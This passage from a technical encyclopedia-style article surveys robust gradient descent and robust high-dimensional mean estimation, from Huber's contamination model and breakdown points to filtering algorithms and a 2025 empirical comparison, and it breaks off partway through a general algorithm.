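# Robust gradient descent on corrupted or out-of-distribution data

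## Gradients, corrupted data and the classical breakdown point (1960s to 1980s)

Robust gradient descent is a family of methods for fitting models to data when some of the data are errors, forgeries or examples from the wrong population. Ordinary training takes an average over all the examples, and one bad example can move an average any distance. Robust methods replace that average with an estimate that a minority of bad examples can move only a limited distance. They combine gradient descent, the standard procedure for training machine-learning models, with robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s around the simpler problem of finding the centre of a batch of measurements when a few of them are wrong.

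Inliers are samples from the distribution one wants to learn. Outliers are all other samples, whether accidental or planted. The corruption fraction, written ε, is the share of samples that are outliers.

### The gradient is a mean

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly θ fits one example z, and training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over n examples. Gradient descent gets there in small steps. At the current θ it computes the gradient of each example's loss (the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase), averages the n vectors, and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

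θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θₜ; zᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and the procedure repeats until the steps become negligible.

The goal is a low expected loss on the distribution P of inliers, R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)] with z drawn from P, and the average loss over the training examples is only a proxy for it. Statisticians call R(θ) the true or population risk. Under mild conditions one can swap the derivative and the expectation, so ∇R(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ; z)], which is the mean of the distribution of single-example gradients at θ. Ordinary gradient descent estimates this mean with the sample average, but any other estimator of a mean can be used instead, and using a robust one makes the gradient step robust.

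Prasad, Suggala and colleagues built a general method on this observation in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). Holland and Ikeda had reached it a year earlier in *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (2017). They showed on a two-dimensional toy problem that reweighting the observations before descending gave a much lower average risk over many trials, with less variation between them. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) still uses this idea, writing the gradient as an expectation and then substituting a robust estimate.

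The older approach was to minimise a modified loss in which large errors count for less. Prasad and colleagues object that the versions with strong guarantees often require non-convex optimisation that nobody knows how to do efficiently. They keep the original loss and make each gradient step robust instead.

Suppose ten people measure a rod one metre long. Nine write down 1, and the tenth, working in millimetres, writes 1,000. The model is a single number θ and the loss is ½(θ − z)², so the gradient from a reading z is θ − z. At θ = 0, nine of the gradients are −1 and one is −1,000. Their average is −100.9, so with step size η = ½ the first step lands on 50.45. Descent converges to θ = 100.9, where the average gradient is zero because the nine good readings contribute 99.9 each and the bad one contributes −899.1. If each step uses the median of the ten gradients instead, the gradient at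 θ = 0 is −1, the first step lands on 0.5, the next on 0.75, and the sequence converges to 1. If the tenth person had written a billion, ordinary descent would have converged to about 100 million, while the median version would have taken exactly the same steps as before.

However, the goal is to estimate a mean, which can differ from the median. For waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is about 0.69, so descent on the median gradient would settle near 0.69 even on clean data. This difference doesn't appear in the rod example because all its inliers are equal.

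### Curvature and spread

How much harm a wrong gradient does depends on the curvature of R, whose largest value is L and smallest is μ. In the form Prasad and colleagues use, the gap between R(θ₁) and its linear approximation from θ₂ lies between (μ/2)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² and (L/2)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². A large L requires short steps, because long ones overshoot. A small μ means that R is nearly flat in some direction, where progress is slow and errors in the gradient do the most damage. The ratio L/μ is called the condition number. If every estimated gradient is within a distance e of the true one, descent can stop only where the true gradient has length e or less, and every such point lies within e/μ of the minimum.

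In linear regression with squared loss, L and μ are the largest and smallest variances of the inputs over all directions. In logistic regression the curvature falls towards zero as θ grows, so Prasad and colleagues confine θ to a bounded set to keep μ positive.

The spread of the gradients themselves matters just as much. For vectors, spread is described by the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in any direction. Its top eigenvalue is the largest variance in any single direction. Its trace is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, which equals the average squared distance from the mean. The trace can be much larger than the top eigenvalue. If gradients have 10,000 coordinates that vary independently with variance 1, the top eigenvalue is 1 and the trace is 10,000. A typical gradient then lies about 100 units from the mean, but differs from it by only about 1 along any fixed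 direction.

### Random contamination and an adversary who looks first

Peter Huber, the Swiss statistician whose 1964 paper founded the mathematical theory, modelled bad data as a mixture:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

In Huber contamination, each sample comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. An adversary who knows P may choose Q, but must do so before seeing the data. The inliers are still a random sample from P.

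Strong contamination drops both restrictions. The adversary inspects n clean samples, chooses any fraction ε of them, and replaces those with whatever values do the most harm. It can therefore exploit chance features of the sample. It can also choose which inliers to remove, which Huber's mixture never does, so the remaining inliers are no longer a random sample from the clean distribution.

Suppose the median of a large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is used to estimate the mean, and ε is 0.1. Under Huber contamination, the worst Q puts all its mass far out on one side, say the left, which moves the median by 0.14. Under strong contamination, an adversary can move the largest tenth of the readings far out to the left, which moves the median by 0.25. Both shifts are finite, but the second is nearly twice the first for the same number of bad readings.

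### Huber, Hampel, and Donoho and Huber

The founders of robust statistics were mostly worried about small departures from a model. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, traces the subject to a dispute over how to measure spread. The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation in 1914. Ronald Fisher objected that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient for normal errors, which is correct, but he treated the normal model as exact. In 1960 John Tukey showed that the ranking reverses when as little as 0.2% of the readings come from a normal distribution three times as wide. Huber estimates that real data typically have a gross-error rate between 1% and 10%.

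Huber considered a whole neighbourhood of distributions around the model, such as all the ε-mixtures, and looked for the estimator with the best worst case. For the centre of a normal distribution, this is the T that solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ clips values to the range [−k, k]. For squared loss, xᵢ − T is the single-example gradient with its sign reversed, so gradient descent converges to Huber's estimator if every example's gradient is clipped at k. With k = 1, the ten rod readings give 1.11. The bad reading still affects the estimate, but its effect stops growing once it is more than k away from the estimate. Huber (1984) later proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that estimators of this kind withstand any corruption fraction below one half.

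Frank Hampel's 1968 Berkeley thesis instead considered an infinitesimal amount of contamination. His influence function gives the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a trace of contamination at a point x. For the mean, this rate is x minus the mean, which is unbounded, while for the median it is bounded. Because a derivative describes only small changes, Hampel wanted to know how far from the model one could trust it. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalls that his simplest idea was to use the distance to the nearest pole, the point where the error becomes infinite. He published this distance as the breakdown point in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). His rule of thumb is that the linear approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. Loh's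 lecture slides *Robust statistics* (2023) reproduce Huber's 1972 comparison to a bridge, in which the influence function measures the bridge's response to a tiny load and the breakdown point is the load under which it collapses.

Hampel's definition concerned the limit of infinitely many samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber popularised a finite-sample version, which most people now use. In this version, an adversary replaces k of n data points with arbitrary values, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n at which the adversary can make the estimate's error arbitrarily large. Hampel never saw a need for a single finite-sample definition, since different problems call for different ones. Huber thought the breakdown point was most useful in small samples. He argued that with plenty of data and many outliers, it is better to study the outliers and model them.

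### What each estimator withstands

For the mean, one bad point is enough, so its breakdown point is 1/n.

The trimmed mean discards the g smallest and g largest of n readings, a fraction α at each end, and averages the rest. If at most g readings are bad, every remaining reading lies within the range of the inliers, and so does the average. With g + 1 bad readings on the same side, one of them remains, and the adversary can use it to move the average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore (g + 1)/n, or about α in a large sample.

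The median, the middle reading, is the extreme case of trimming. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give its breakdown point as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The ten rod readings could include four bad ones without disaster, but not five. (Some authors, Loh among them, count the largest number of bad points an estimator survives, which makes every figure smaller by 1/n.)

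Gradients are vectors, and the median can be extended to vectors in more than one way. The two common choices are the median of each coordinate and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median. Its breakdown point is also one half, as Davies and Gather (2005) note in *Breakdown and Groups*. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the data points balance out, and each point contributes one unit vector however far away it is. Suppose εn of the n points are outliers. If the geometric median were far from the inliers, the inliers would all lie in nearly the same direction from it. Their unit vectors would then sum to a vector of length close to (1 − ε)n, which εn outliers cannot cancel while ε is below one half. More precisely, if the inliers fit in a ball of radius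 r, the geometric median lies within r(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε) of the ball's centre. This bound is finite for every ε below one half and goes to infinity as ε approaches one half.

### Why nothing that moves with the data passes one half

Davies and Gather use the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. With λ = 1,000, the points form two identically spaced clusters of three, one around 1.5 and the other around 1,001.5. The true centre could be near 1.5, with three readings moved up by an adversary, or near 1,001.5, with three moved down. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so an estimator must return the same answer, which misses one of the two centres by at least 500. Increasing λ makes this error arbitrarily large.

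The argument applies to estimators that move with the data, so that adding λ to every reading adds λ to the estimate. Suppose such an estimator had an error of at most b whenever half the readings were bad. If the lower cloud is treated as genuine, the estimate must lie within b of the lower centre. Shifting everything down by λ, applying the same guarantee to the upper cloud and shifting back shows that the estimate must also lie within b of the upper centre. The centres are λ apart, so these can't both be true when λ exceeds 2b. Rousseeuw, commenting on the 2005 paper, dates the limit to Donoho's 1982 work and says that it is sharp, since the median attains it.

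The limit does not hold without that condition. For example, an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down. A more realistic example is an estimate restricted to a range known in advance to contain the centre, such as 0 to 10, which also has a breakdown point of 1.

The limit also depends on the clouds being indistinguishable. If the fourth reading is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the clouds differ in shape, and Davies and Gather can define an estimator that moves with the data and does not break down on this sample. Hampel was unimpressed. He guessed that such an estimator would have a breakdown point of 0.005 under his original definition, which allows for tiny shifts in all the readings as well as huge shifts in a few. Davies and Gather also had a more natural case in mind, in which a few points lying almost exactly on a straight line can be recoverable when 99% of the data are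 noise. Differences among the inliers, by contrast, can bring the tolerable fraction of corrupted data below one half.

### A finite error can still be a large one

The breakdown point records only whether the worst-case error is finite. An estimator that returns the median plus one million has a breakdown point of one half, and nobody would want it. Even for sensible estimators the size of the error needs separate treatment. Under Huber contamination of a standard normal distribution, Loh gives the median's worst error in large samples as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding normal quantile. Against an adversary who can also remove inliers, the same reasoning gives Φ⁻¹(½ + ε). In standard deviations:

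| Corruption fraction ε | Worst error, Huber contamination | Worst error, strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

More data will not shrink these numbers, because although the random error of an estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n, the bias from lopsided contamination stays the same. Loh's slides include a proof that, under Huber contamination, no estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

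Maximising the breakdown point can make an estimator worse. Least median of squares, a regression method that minimises the median squared error instead of the mean, has a breakdown point near one half in large samples, but its random error shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Huber shows that on some experimental designs the method becomes sensitive to errors as small as rounding errors. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure with a breakdown point below 5%.

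An estimator that has not broken down has a finite error, but that error can still be large, especially for gradients with thousands of coordinates. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various estimators that reject apparent outliers and average the rest break down at a corruption fraction of 1/(d + 1) or less in d dimensions. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half in any dimension, but the bound on its error is proportional to the radius of the cloud of inliers, which grows roughly as the square root of the trace of the covariance matrix. With 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1 and a tenth of the data corrupted, the bound is about 100, while the standard deviation in any single direction is 1.

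## Filtering: accurate means in high dimensions (2016 onwards)

An adversary who controls a tenth of the data can do far more damage in 10,000 dimensions than in one, without putting a single point anywhere unusual. Suppose the inliers follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and take their true mean as the origin. Nearly all the inliers then lie at a distance of 100, give or take 2. The adversary puts its outliers at the point whose 10,000 coordinates all equal 1. That point is also at distance 100, so no test of length can separate it from the inliers. Each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation from the mean, so no single coordinate looks odd either. (Exact duplicates would be easy to spot, but a little noise around the point would disguise them and barely change the figures below.)

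### How the classical estimators fail

With a very large sample, these outliers move the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10. The coordinate-wise median does worse. The outliers shift it by 0.14 in each coordinate, the worst case for Huber contamination in one dimension. Each shift is small, but across 10,000 coordinates they combine to a distance of 0.14 × √10,000 = 14.

The geometric median ends up about 11 from the origin. At a distance t from the origin towards the outliers, the unit vector towards an inlier is almost perpendicular to the direction of the outliers, and its component back towards the origin is only t/√(t² + d), where d is the dimension. The unit vectors towards the outliers all point the same way, away from the origin. Since inliers make up nine tenths of the data and outliers one tenth, the two groups balance when that component is 1/9, which happens when t is about 11.

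All these errors grow in proportion to ε√d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove this for the geometric median in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. The geometric median's breakdown point of one half does not prevent this growth. Discarding points too far from the center and averaging the rest has the same problem, because the damaging outliers are no further from the center than the inliers.

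Tukey proposed a median in 1975 whose error from contamination does not grow with the dimension. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of any flat boundary through that point, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Under Huber contamination the true mean has a depth of at least about (1 − ε)/2, because every boundary through it leaves half the inliers on each side. For a point at distance t from the true mean, some boundary has only a share 1 − Φ(t) of the inliers beyond it, plus at most all of the outliers, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The deepest point must be at least as deep as the true mean, so it satisfies Φ(t) ≤ ½ + ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, t is at most 0.28 in any number of dimensions.

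It is hard to compute, because finding the depth of even one point means considering every direction, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) point to similar hardness results for essentially every robust estimator that statisticians had proposed. The methods that ran in reasonable time tolerated only a corruption fraction that shrank as the dimension grew. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a follow-up from the same group, calls this "a striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency".

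### A large shift needs a large variance

Diakonikolas and colleagues and Lai and colleagues found ways out independently in 2016. Both start from the covariance matrix of the corrupted data.

In the example, the inliers have variance 1 along the direction from the origin to the outliers. The outliers lie 100 units away, so the mixture's variance along this direction is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100², or about 901. Along any one coordinate axis, the mixture's variance is only 0.99. The outliers are therefore obvious along the right direction, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. One can approximate it with little computation by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix.

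An adversary might hope to avoid this by shifting the mean without raising the variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules that out. Suppose n points remain in the sample and a share β of them are outliers. Let m̂ be the average of all n points, u any unit vector, and λ the top eigenvalue of their covariance. Then

(1/n) Σ_outliers u·(xᵢ − m̂) ≤ √β · √[(1/n) Σ_outliers (u·(xᵢ − m̂))²] ≤ √(βλ)

The first step is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the outliers' squared deviations are only part of the total, which, divided by n, is the variance along u and is at most λ. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the inliers' deviations along u cancel those of the outliers. The inliers are a fraction 1 − β of the points, so their mean lies within √(βλ)/(1 − β) of m̂ in every direction.

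For β = 0.1 and λ = 901, the bound is 10.5, close to the actual shift of 10. With λ = 2, it would be 0.5. So if the variance is small in every direction, the average is safe to use, even if some outliers remain. If the adversary spreads its outliers over 1,000 perpendicular directions, still at distance 100, the largest variance falls to 1.9, which might escape notice, but the shift in the mean falls to 0.32.

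The lemma concerns the mean of the remaining inliers, but under strong contamination the adversary has also deleted some inliers. Applying the same inequality to the original clean sample, with the deleted points treated as the outliers, bounds the effect of these deletions. If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, deleting a share ε of them moves their mean by at most √ε/(1 − ε), or 0.35 for ε = 0.1. The shift is smaller for normal data. Deleting the largest tenth of a standard normal sample moves its mean by 0.195.

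Normal inliers also allow a sharper certificate, because their variance is known. Even after the adversary deletes a share ε of them, the rest have variance at least 1 − O(ε log(1/ε)) in every direction. If λ is at most 1 + δ, the outliers can therefore contribute at most δ + O(ε log(1/ε)), and this excess replaces λ in the inequality. The resulting error bound is of order √(εδ) + ε√(log(1/ε)). *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) states the 2016 lemma in this form.

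### The filter

If some direction does have a large variance, the outliers must be responsible for most of it, so they must tend to lie further out along that direction than the inliers do. Filtering removes the extreme points and checks again. For normal inliers with variance 1 in every direction, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Discard any points absurdly far from the rest.
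2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction u in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along u. Find a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would allow, and remove all the points beyond it.
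5. Return to step 2.

The cut-off is T + δ, where T is any distance beyond which the tail is too heavy, and the margin δ = 3√(ε(λ − 1)) allows for the outliers having shifted the average. In the example, δ is 28.5 and T = 10 works, so the cut-off is 38.5. The outliers lie 90 from the shifted average and the inliers about 10, so one round removes every outlier and no inliers.

A suitable cut-off always exists when λ is too large, because if the tail were within the permitted limit at every distance, the outliers would be too close to the centre to produce so much variance. Each removal takes out more outliers than inliers, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after a number of rounds proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. It needs about d/ε² samples, or a million in the example. The algorithm also takes ε as an input. If ε is unknown, one can run the algorithm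 for a grid of values and choose among the answers with a test on held-out data.

This relies on knowing how fast the tails of the inliers should fall off. If we know only that their variance is at most 1 in every direction, there is no known tail to compare with, and no fixed cut-off is safe. The filter can then choose its threshold at random. Let sᵢ be the distance of point i from the average along u, and let M be the largest of these distances. The filter draws a number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z (the square root of a uniform random number has this density) and removes every point with sᵢ ≥ ZM. It removes point i when Z is at most sᵢ/M, which happens with probability sᵢ²/M². The expected number of outliers removed is therefore the sum of sᵢ² over the outliers, divided by M², and likewise for the inliers. These sums are the two groups' contributions to the variance along u, so whenever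 the outliers contribute at least half of the variance, the filter removes at least as many outliers as inliers in expectation.

We still need to check that the outliers contribute at least half. The inliers contribute their own variance, which is at most 1, plus a term from the displacement of the average, which is at most βλ/(1 − β) by the lemma. For β = 0.1 the total is at most 1 + λ/9. This is less than λ/2 when λ exceeds about 2.6, so the filter can continue until λ falls to a modest constant. Setting the stopping level somewhat above 2.6 leaves room for unlucky rounds. Each round removes the point with sᵢ = M, so there are at most n rounds. Since there are only εn outliers, the expected number of inliers removed over the whole run is at most εn.

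This guarantee holds only in expectation. In the running example, every outlier has a score of 90 and every inlier a score near 10. Almost every draw removes all the outliers and nothing else, but about one in 81 is so low that it also removes most of the inliers. Measuring distances along u from the median instead of the average would reduce the risk to roughly one in 10,000 for each inlier. One can also run the filter several times.

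### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues use the covariance differently. Their algorithm works on half of the directions at a time and doesn't need to identify which points are outliers.

The algorithm first limits each point's contribution with a weight that falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median. An estimate of the trace sets the scale, so a point much further out than a typical inlier hardly counts. The algorithm then computes the weighted covariance and splits the space into the half of the directions with the largest variance and the half with the smallest. It uses the average in the low-variance half. In the high-variance half it repeats the procedure, halving the dimension each time, until one dimension is left, where it takes the ordinary median.

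Taking the median along the top eigenvector can fail because an adversary can set up a decoy. The adversary places a tenth of the outliers far out on both sides of the mean along one axis, where they raise the variance but cancel in the average. It places the rest at a single point in a perpendicular direction, less than a third as far out, where they shift the average but add less variance than the decoys. The top eigenvector then points along the decoy axis, perpendicular to the true shift. But an adversary can't set up decoys in half of the directions. After the weighting, the outliers can add at most order εd to the trace, so in the half of the directions with the least variance, the excess variance is at most order ε per direction. By the lemma, the average in that half is off by order ε.

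There are about log₂ d rounds, 14 in the example, and each contributes an error of order ε in directions perpendicular to those of the other rounds. The squares of perpendicular errors add, so the total error is of order ε√log d, which depends only slightly on the dimension. The method also works for non-normal inliers with bounded fourth moments, with an error of order ε^(3/4)·√log d when the variance is the same in every direction. Lai and colleagues report that their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions.

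### The smallest achievable error

If all we know about the inliers is that the top eigenvalue of their covariance is at most 1, the filter's error is of order √ε, and no estimator can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The limit follows from comparing two cases. In the first, the inliers equal 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so their variance is just under 1 and their mean is √ε. In the second, the inliers all equal 0, but an adversary moves a share ε of the points to 1/√ε. The two data sets look the same, but the inliers' means differ by √ε. For ε = 0.1, any estimator must therefore be wrong by at least 0.16 in one of the two cases, however many samples it has. Lai and colleagues use a similar pair to show that inliers with bounded fourth moments force an error of order ε^(3/4).

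For normal inliers, the unavoidable error is of order ε. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can turn two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.28 apart into the same mixture by adding to each the part of the other that it lacks. Every estimator therefore has an error of at least 0.14 on one of them. Adding dimensions raises this limit by at most a constant factor, and Tukey's median achieves an error of order ε in any dimension. The filter's error is slightly larger, of order ε√log(1/ε).

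Cheng and colleagues set out the position for normal inliers in their conference slides, which this table condenses:

| Estimator | Order of the error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | ε√d | polynomial |
| Geometric median | ε√d | polynomial |
| Pruning by length, then averaging | ε√d | polynomial |
| Tukey's median | ε | exponential in d |
| Recursive halving (2016) | ε√log d | polynomial |
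| Filtering (2016) | ε√log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Fastest filter-type methods (2019) | ε√log(1/ε) | nearly proportional to the size of the data |

The remaining factor √log(1/ε) seems to be unavoidable for algorithms that finish in reasonable time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give evidence for this with a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which cannot inspect individual data points but can obtain the approximate average of any function over the distribution. To improve on ε√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor, such an algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial in d or unrealistically precise answers. Most known estimation methods, including filtering, can be recast as statistical-query algorithms, so the bound explains why the usual techniques have not achieved a smaller error. It does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind, since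 some problems, such as solving linear equations modulo 2, are easy in general but infeasible with statistical queries.

Researchers treat the barrier as probably real. Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, uses the same lower bound to argue that an error of order ε log(1/ε) is likely the best that fast algorithms can achieve for covariance matrices. In any case, fast algorithms for the mean lose only a factor of 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001, whereas the classical medians lose a factor of 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

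Recent work is mostly about faster algorithms and means with known structure. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, study means with only k non-zero coordinates, where k is much smaller than d. Their filter looks for large variance along directions that involve few coordinates, so the number of samples it needs grows with k and only logarithmically with d. Searching for these directions is the slow part. The standard method took time of order d⁴, while theirs takes order d² for very small k. Its errors remain of order √ε under bounded covariance and of order ε, up to logarithmic factors, when the tails are as light as those of a normal distribution. They also report that earlier papers misapplied a concentration inequality in the light-tailed case, which invalidated those papers' claims for non-normal distributions, and they supply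 a correct proof.

### Gradient descent on the weights

Instead of removing points one batch at a time, an algorithm can give each point a weight wᵢ and look for weights under which no direction has a large variance. The weights sum to 1 and each is at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n), so they cover at least a share 1 − 2ε of the data and can't concentrate on a few points. Diakonikolas and colleagues had already used such weights in 2016, in a second algorithm based on convex programming, which is slow.

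Cheng and colleagues asked whether plain gradient descent would do. The quantity to minimise is the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. It is not a convex function of the weights, because the weighted average m_w is itself part of the covariance, so in principle descent could get stuck at a bad point. Each step finds the direction u of largest variance and computes the derivative of that variance with respect to each weight:

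(u·xᵢ)² − 2(u·xᵢ)(u·m_w) = (u·(xᵢ − m_w))² − (u·m_w)²

The last term is the same for every point, so a step acts as a gradual version of the filter, lowering the weight of the points furthest from the average along the worst direction, relative to the other points. A projection then brings the weights back within their limits.

Wherever descent stops, the weighted average has an error of order ε√log(1/ε), whatever the starting weights. To see why, suppose it stopped at a point where the average is off by a distance r much larger than that. By the lemma, the variance in the worst direction, u, exceeds 1 by at least an amount of order r²/ε. The inliers contribute only about 1, so the excess comes from the outliers. Their total weight is at most about 2ε, so at least one outlier with positive weight has a squared deviation of order r²/ε² or more. At least 2εn points are below their maximum weight,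 and at least half of these are inliers. At least one of these inliers lies close to the true mean along u, with a squared deviation of order log(1/ε) at most. Moving a little weight from that outlier to that inlier reduces the variance, so descent would not have stopped there.

The proven running time is less attractive. The bound on the number of steps is about n²d⁴ up to logarithmic factors, or nd³/ε for a smoothed version of the objective. Even for 500 points in 500 dimensions, n²d⁴ is more than 10¹⁶. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that other methods have better speed guarantees. They value the result mainly because it explains why the problem is tractable at all, and they hope that descent will be more stable in practice than methods with carefully tuned thresholds.

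### Fewer samples than dimensions

The guarantees above assume about d/ε² samples, but gradients often have far more coordinates than there are examples to average. With so few examples, even clean data give a poor estimate of the mean. The average of n standard normal vectors in d dimensions is typically off by √(d/n), so 500 clean samples in 500 dimensions leave an error of about 1.

In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested eleven estimators and several variants in this regime. Their default setting was 500 samples in 500 dimensions with ε = 0.1. They varied each of these values, drew five data sets per setting, and measured the distance between the estimate and the true mean. Their benchmark was the average of the inliers alone, which a real user could not compute.

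The original filter failed completely because of its stopping rule. The published code stops when λ falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. But 500 clean normal samples in 500 dimensions have a top eigenvalue near 4 from sampling variation alone, so the filter kept removing points until hardly any were left. The standard formula for the top eigenvalue of clean data, (1 + √(d/n))², implies that the old threshold is safe only with about eleven times as many samples as dimensions. Anderson and Phillips replaced it with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is about 6 in the default setting and tends to 1 as the sample grows.

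They made the same change to quantum entropy scoring, a 2019 method by Dong, Hopkins and Li. It works like the filter, but it scores each point on all the high-variance directions at once instead of only the top one. On a simple corrupted normal sample in 500 dimensions, the results were:

| Estimator | Error, 500 samples | Error, 200 samples | Seconds, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
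| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Recursive halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82.4 |

With a tenth of the data corrupted, 450 or 180 inliers remain, and averaging them gives an expected error of 1.05 or 1.67, respectively. The corrected methods match this almost exactly, so they remove practically all of the harm from the outliers, even though the sample sizes are well outside the range that the theorems cover. Gradient descent on the weights needed 15 steps rather than 10¹⁶.

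The other results on normal data fit the theory well. When the outliers formed a tight cluster at distance √d from the mean, much as in the running example, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians helped little, and at high corruption fractions they seemed to do worse than the plain average. The median of means, which splits the data into ten groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the ten averages, did unexpectedly well. It nearly matched the best methods at low corruption but got worse quickly as ε grew. When the adversary only deleted inliers, no method beat the plain average, since a filter can't restore missing points and the error from losing them is of order ε anyway.

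These tests favour the robust methods in two ways. Anderson and Phillips gave every algorithm the true value of ε, although they found that the best ones also work with an overestimate. Their outliers followed fixed patterns from the literature, and an attack tailored to a particular algorithm and its new threshold might do more damage.

The theory predicted performance much less well on real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for a piece of farmland and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They ran the sentences through four language models and extracted each model's vector for the word in context. They then tried to estimate the mean of the farmland vectors with some of the branch-of-study vectors mixed in. The corrected filter failed badly on all four models, and it did worse than the plain average even without any corruption. Recursive halving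 was unreliable too. Quantum entropy scoring came close to the average of the inliers on every model, but only with an extra rule that stops it once it has removed a fraction 2ε of the data. The same rule barely helped the filter. A crude method also did well on most of the models. It makes a rough estimate from half of the data, discards the points in the other half that are furthest from that estimate, and averages the rest of that half.

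A shortage of data does not fully explain this, because in a similar experiment with images of cats and dogs, the filter still did no better than the plain average when samples far outnumbered dimensions. Anderson and Phillips attribute the failure to the filter's assumption about the covariance. The filter compares the variance in every direction with 1, but they had rescaled the data only so that the average variance was 1. Language-model vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so even uncorrupted data fail the test. However, quantum entropy scoring uses the same threshold, and no theorem explains why it performs so much better.

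Results on non-normal synthetic data were mixed. When the inliers came from a heavy-tailed t-distribution, the filter, the recursion and gradient descent on the weights all beat the average of the inliers, which is a poor estimator when extreme values are common. When the inliers formed three equal groups, centred on the points whose coordinates are all 1, all 0 and all −1, the filter's results got worse as corruption rose. In 500 dimensions, the distances between these groups alone give clean data a variance of about 334 along the line through their centres. Even after rescaling, that is about 200 times the filter's assumed variance, and Anderson and Phillips suspect that the filter sometimes removed an entire group.

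## Robust gradient descent: cleaning the gradient at every step (2017 onwards)

Gradient descent has to estimate a new mean gradient at every step. The gradients and their spread change as θ moves, so an estimator can be accurate at one θ and poor at another. Whether the run succeeds depends on how these errors build up.

One of the earliest versions dealt with heavy tails, where rare but genuine examples produce very large gradients. In *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent*, Holland and Ikeda estimate the mean of each gradient coordinate separately, much as Huber estimated the centre of a sample. An example's influence grows with its distance from the estimate and then levels off, at a scale equal to the coordinate's estimated spread multiplied by √(n/log(2/δ)). Here n is the number of examples and δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. With 10,000 examples and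 δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 43, so ordinary examples count almost in full and only extreme values lose influence.

The method needs only a finite variance. When μ is positive, the gap between the final risk and the lowest possible risk falls roughly as d²/n. The method does not protect against planted data. Holland and Ikeda suggest measuring the spread around the plain average, so a single large enough gradient can increase the scale, and the estimate with it, without limit.

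### The algorithm

Prasad and colleagues gave the method a general form that works with any robust mean estimator:

1. Split the n examples into T batches, one for each step.
2. At step t, compute the gradient of every example in batch t at the current θ.
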